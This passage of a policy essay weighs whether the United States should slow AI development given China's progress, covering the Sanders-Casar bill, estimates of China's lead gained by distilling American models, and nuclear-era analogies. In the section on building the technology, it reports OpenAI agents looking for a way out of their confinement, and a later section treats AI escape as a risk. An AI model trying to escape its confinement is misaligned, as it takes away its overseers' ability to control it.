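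A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar call the prison term "similar to" existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They do not say they copied it, so calling the bill nuclear law applied to AI would be an exaggeration.

The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. Critics who say that China would carry on address only the pause and the ban, which are self-restraint, and ignore these international measures. Still, the pause would start immediately, while the agreements might never be reached. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban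 artificial superintelligence*.

### Is China racing, and how close is it?

The first premise of the restriction argument is that the rival wants the technology. This premise is far stronger for China than it was for Germany, because China is clearly trying to build advanced AI. Its companies release capable models several times a year, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that President Xi Jinping is putting large sums into making the country self-sufficient in AI, from chips to software.

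It is less certain that China is sprinting for superintelligence, a larger aim than building good commercial models. The most alarming versions of the argument require such a sprint. Meeting Haydn Belfield's standard of high confidence that a rival is sprinting would take better evidence than Chinese policy documents, which often describe hopes.

The second premise is that the rival could succeed in time to matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. An autumn 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, accepts a gap of six to seven months but suggests the true gap is about two months longer. Epoch counts from public release, and American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

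A lead of seven to nine months is much smaller than the two years or more the Americans had over Germany. Germany also had to finish a bomb before it lost the war. China has no such deadline, and will very probably match today's best American models within a year or so. The important question is whether being some months behind at a crucial moment would do the United States much harm.

### Would an American slowdown slow China?

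The third premise, that a restriction would bind us but not the rival, is doubtful for an American slowdown. According to the ChinaTalk analysis, Chinese laboratories get much of their progress from American ones, so a slowdown could hold them back too.

The best-known method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The author prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind others to save effort, because Chinese companies gain in other ways too. They can adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work and buy training data a few months later for much less money, and some also steal.

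The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation has cut the American lead over China in AI by about 6.5 months. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about half that. ChinaTalk accordingly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely.

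The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a cut in American computing power would shorten the American lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The table assumes that this rate holds and that Chinese computing power stays the same. Nobody knows how much drafting would still help China if the lead shrank, so the table shows two possibilities.

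| American computing power kept | Advantage over Chinese laboratories | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting still recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting still recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

American companies would probably stay ahead if they gave up half their computing power, but giving up three-quarters might erase their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, which seems right for moderate cuts.

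Delaying releases would reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or widen. York argued similarly that the Soviets would have taken longer to build a hydrogen bomb without the American test to learn from.

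A long halt would be different. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models, catch up within perhaps a year, and then continue at the speed their own chips allowed. They would probably slow down at that point, because they would no longer have more advanced American models to learn from. But they would not stop, and the Sanders-Casar pause has no fixed end.

The estimates are uncertain. The Institute for Progress had little evidence to calibrate its figure for distillation, and other estimates vary considerably. American companies are also trying to stop the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will then do less to slow China. A government that counted both the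 wider lead and China's dependence on American progress as reasons it could slow down would be counting the same months twice.

### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei's rule requires somebody to decide how much of its lead the United States can give up. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer, she writes, is that a larger lead is always better. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". One way to enlarge it is to let AI speed up American AI research, which his plan is meant to slow.

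Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people point to some other Chinese strength, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. People also mention Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

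Her evidence about Washington is anecdotal, but the pattern resembles General Groves's demand for certainty about Germany. If no lead can ever be large enough, no evidence about China can change the decision. Some worries about the lead are still reasonable. The first Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than American intelligence expected, and many people underestimated the Chinese company DeepSeek before it released its January 2025 model.

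### What would a Chinese lead do?

Anthropic argues for staying ahead because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. The argument is serious because China's government already watches and censors its citizens on a huge scale. But a Chinese government with models as good as today's American ones could do most of this without being first.

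The stronger claim is that whoever leads in AI would gain lasting power over everyone else. According to Transformer, this belief helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, and how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

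The American nuclear monopoly, which won few concessions from Stalin, supports his doubts. A lead of a few months in software seems unlikely to win more from a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. But Amodei worries that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, a small lead might keep growing until the country behind could not defend itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see real evidence that AI may come to automate AI research fully, but think it less clear how much that would speed progress. The fourth premise, that it would be disastrous for a rival to be first, depends heavily on the size of that speedup.

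The fifth premise is that building the technology ourselves would prevent or offset the harm. Being ahead does help with defence. For example, Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to its Claude Mythos 5 model before wider release so that they could repair weaknesses in their software. But the agents at OpenAI looked for a way out of their confinement, which a stored atomic bomb would not do. A careless winner might cause the disaster itself, so the share of harm that building averts, in the rule for deciding whether to build a weapon, could even be negative.

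The winner of an AI race would also need a plan for using its lead. The online essay *Winning arms races* compares AI companies with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who should have asked what they would do with the bomb once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no real rival project. It calls asking the new AI systems for a way out "an unserious response". That seems fair, since a lead protects people only if its holder uses the extra time.

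### Where AI differs from the bomb

The differences do not all favour one side, and several of them help both.

**Rivals' released models can be tested.** The Allies had to hunt for signs of hidden German work, but anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out, so a false alarm on the scale of the missile gap should be easier to catch. But outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) cites RAND experts who expect progress in AI software to be harder to observe than nuclear work was.

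Training the best AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which play roughly the part that fissile material plays for a bomb. Governments can track chips and deny them to a rival, so the United States has options besides self-restraint. Export controls are imperfect, because smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia and Chinese companies can rent them in data centres there. China can also retaliate by withholding the rare earths that American weapons need, an option Germany lacked after the heavy-water raids.

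**Software is easy to copy.** Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be duplicated, so a thief who steals its weights, the numbers that make it work, has the whole model. Every American advance therefore gives China something better to steal or imitate, which weakens the case for racing. Easy copying also weakens the case for treaties, because a cheater with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it and doesn't have to build a reactor.

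**Companies lead AI development rather than governments.** Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise AI as they did the bomb. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that American voters elect the president who controls the nuclear arsenal, and Congress can remove him. Nobody elected the executives who decide when to release an AI model, and their businesses depend on spreading it quickly. But a government can regulate companies that are subject to its laws, which it could not do to a rival's weapons laboratory.

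AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in its financing. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026) attributes today's technology to "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. An AI slowdown might. This helps explain why investors like the argument against restriction, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is true. Tooze also objects that historical analogies console people because they know how the old story ended. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but the contest over AI might turn out worse.

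**AI systems may escape their owners' control.** Gibbons thinks that keeping nuclear weapons secure and under control, which the Pentagon calls surety, is much easier than doing the same for advanced AI models. The danger of escape makes racing riskier, but it also limits what self-restraint can achieve, because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could damage American networks no matter how careful American companies had been.

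### Could Washington and Beijing agree?

That last danger is the strongest reason for a mutual agreement, because an accident in either country could harm the other. Sanders points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they achieved little of substance on AI, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*.

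Amodei's plan is also hard to sell to China. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper is not neutral, but the plan does ask China to join an agreement after the United States has made its lead as large as it can. Stalin faced a similar offer in 1946, when the Baruch Plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the last stage.

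The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two other technology leaders, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, expect a different kind of restraint. They argued in March 2025 that a country racing openly for superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, which would make racing for a monopoly self-defeating. The RAND experts replied that cloud computing spreads the work over many places, which would make it hard to disable. If they are right, neither country can count on sabotage to stop the other.

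An agreement would need inspectors or machines that could check what a data centre was doing without exposing company secrets. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on such tools now. They are not committed to a slowdown, but without the tools, a president who wanted an agreement could not get one that anyone would trust.

### The best case against slowing down

The strongest opponents of an AI slowdown can make their case without the example of Nazi Germany. They can argue that China, unlike wartime Germany, is making a serious effort and is months rather than years behind. If AI starts to improve itself, those months could matter more than the entire four-year US nuclear monopoly did, and Washington might be unable to reverse an early mistake.

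Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds a safety argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the worst outcome is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution, and that a healthy American lead would give the leader room to be careful. He also considers American leadership the only realistic route to a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence. This is a better argument than Wright's or Karp's because it values the lead for the extra time it provides. It works only if somebody eventually uses that time, and Qian found nobody who could say when that would happen.

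Slowing AI could also do harm at home. Fist and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They also warn against rules that put the more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. Delay could mean that people die of diseases AI might have helped cure. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

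These are good reasons not to halt American AI development for years while China continues, but much weaker reasons not to hold a finished model back for six months of testing, since Chinese companies would have to wait for the model too.
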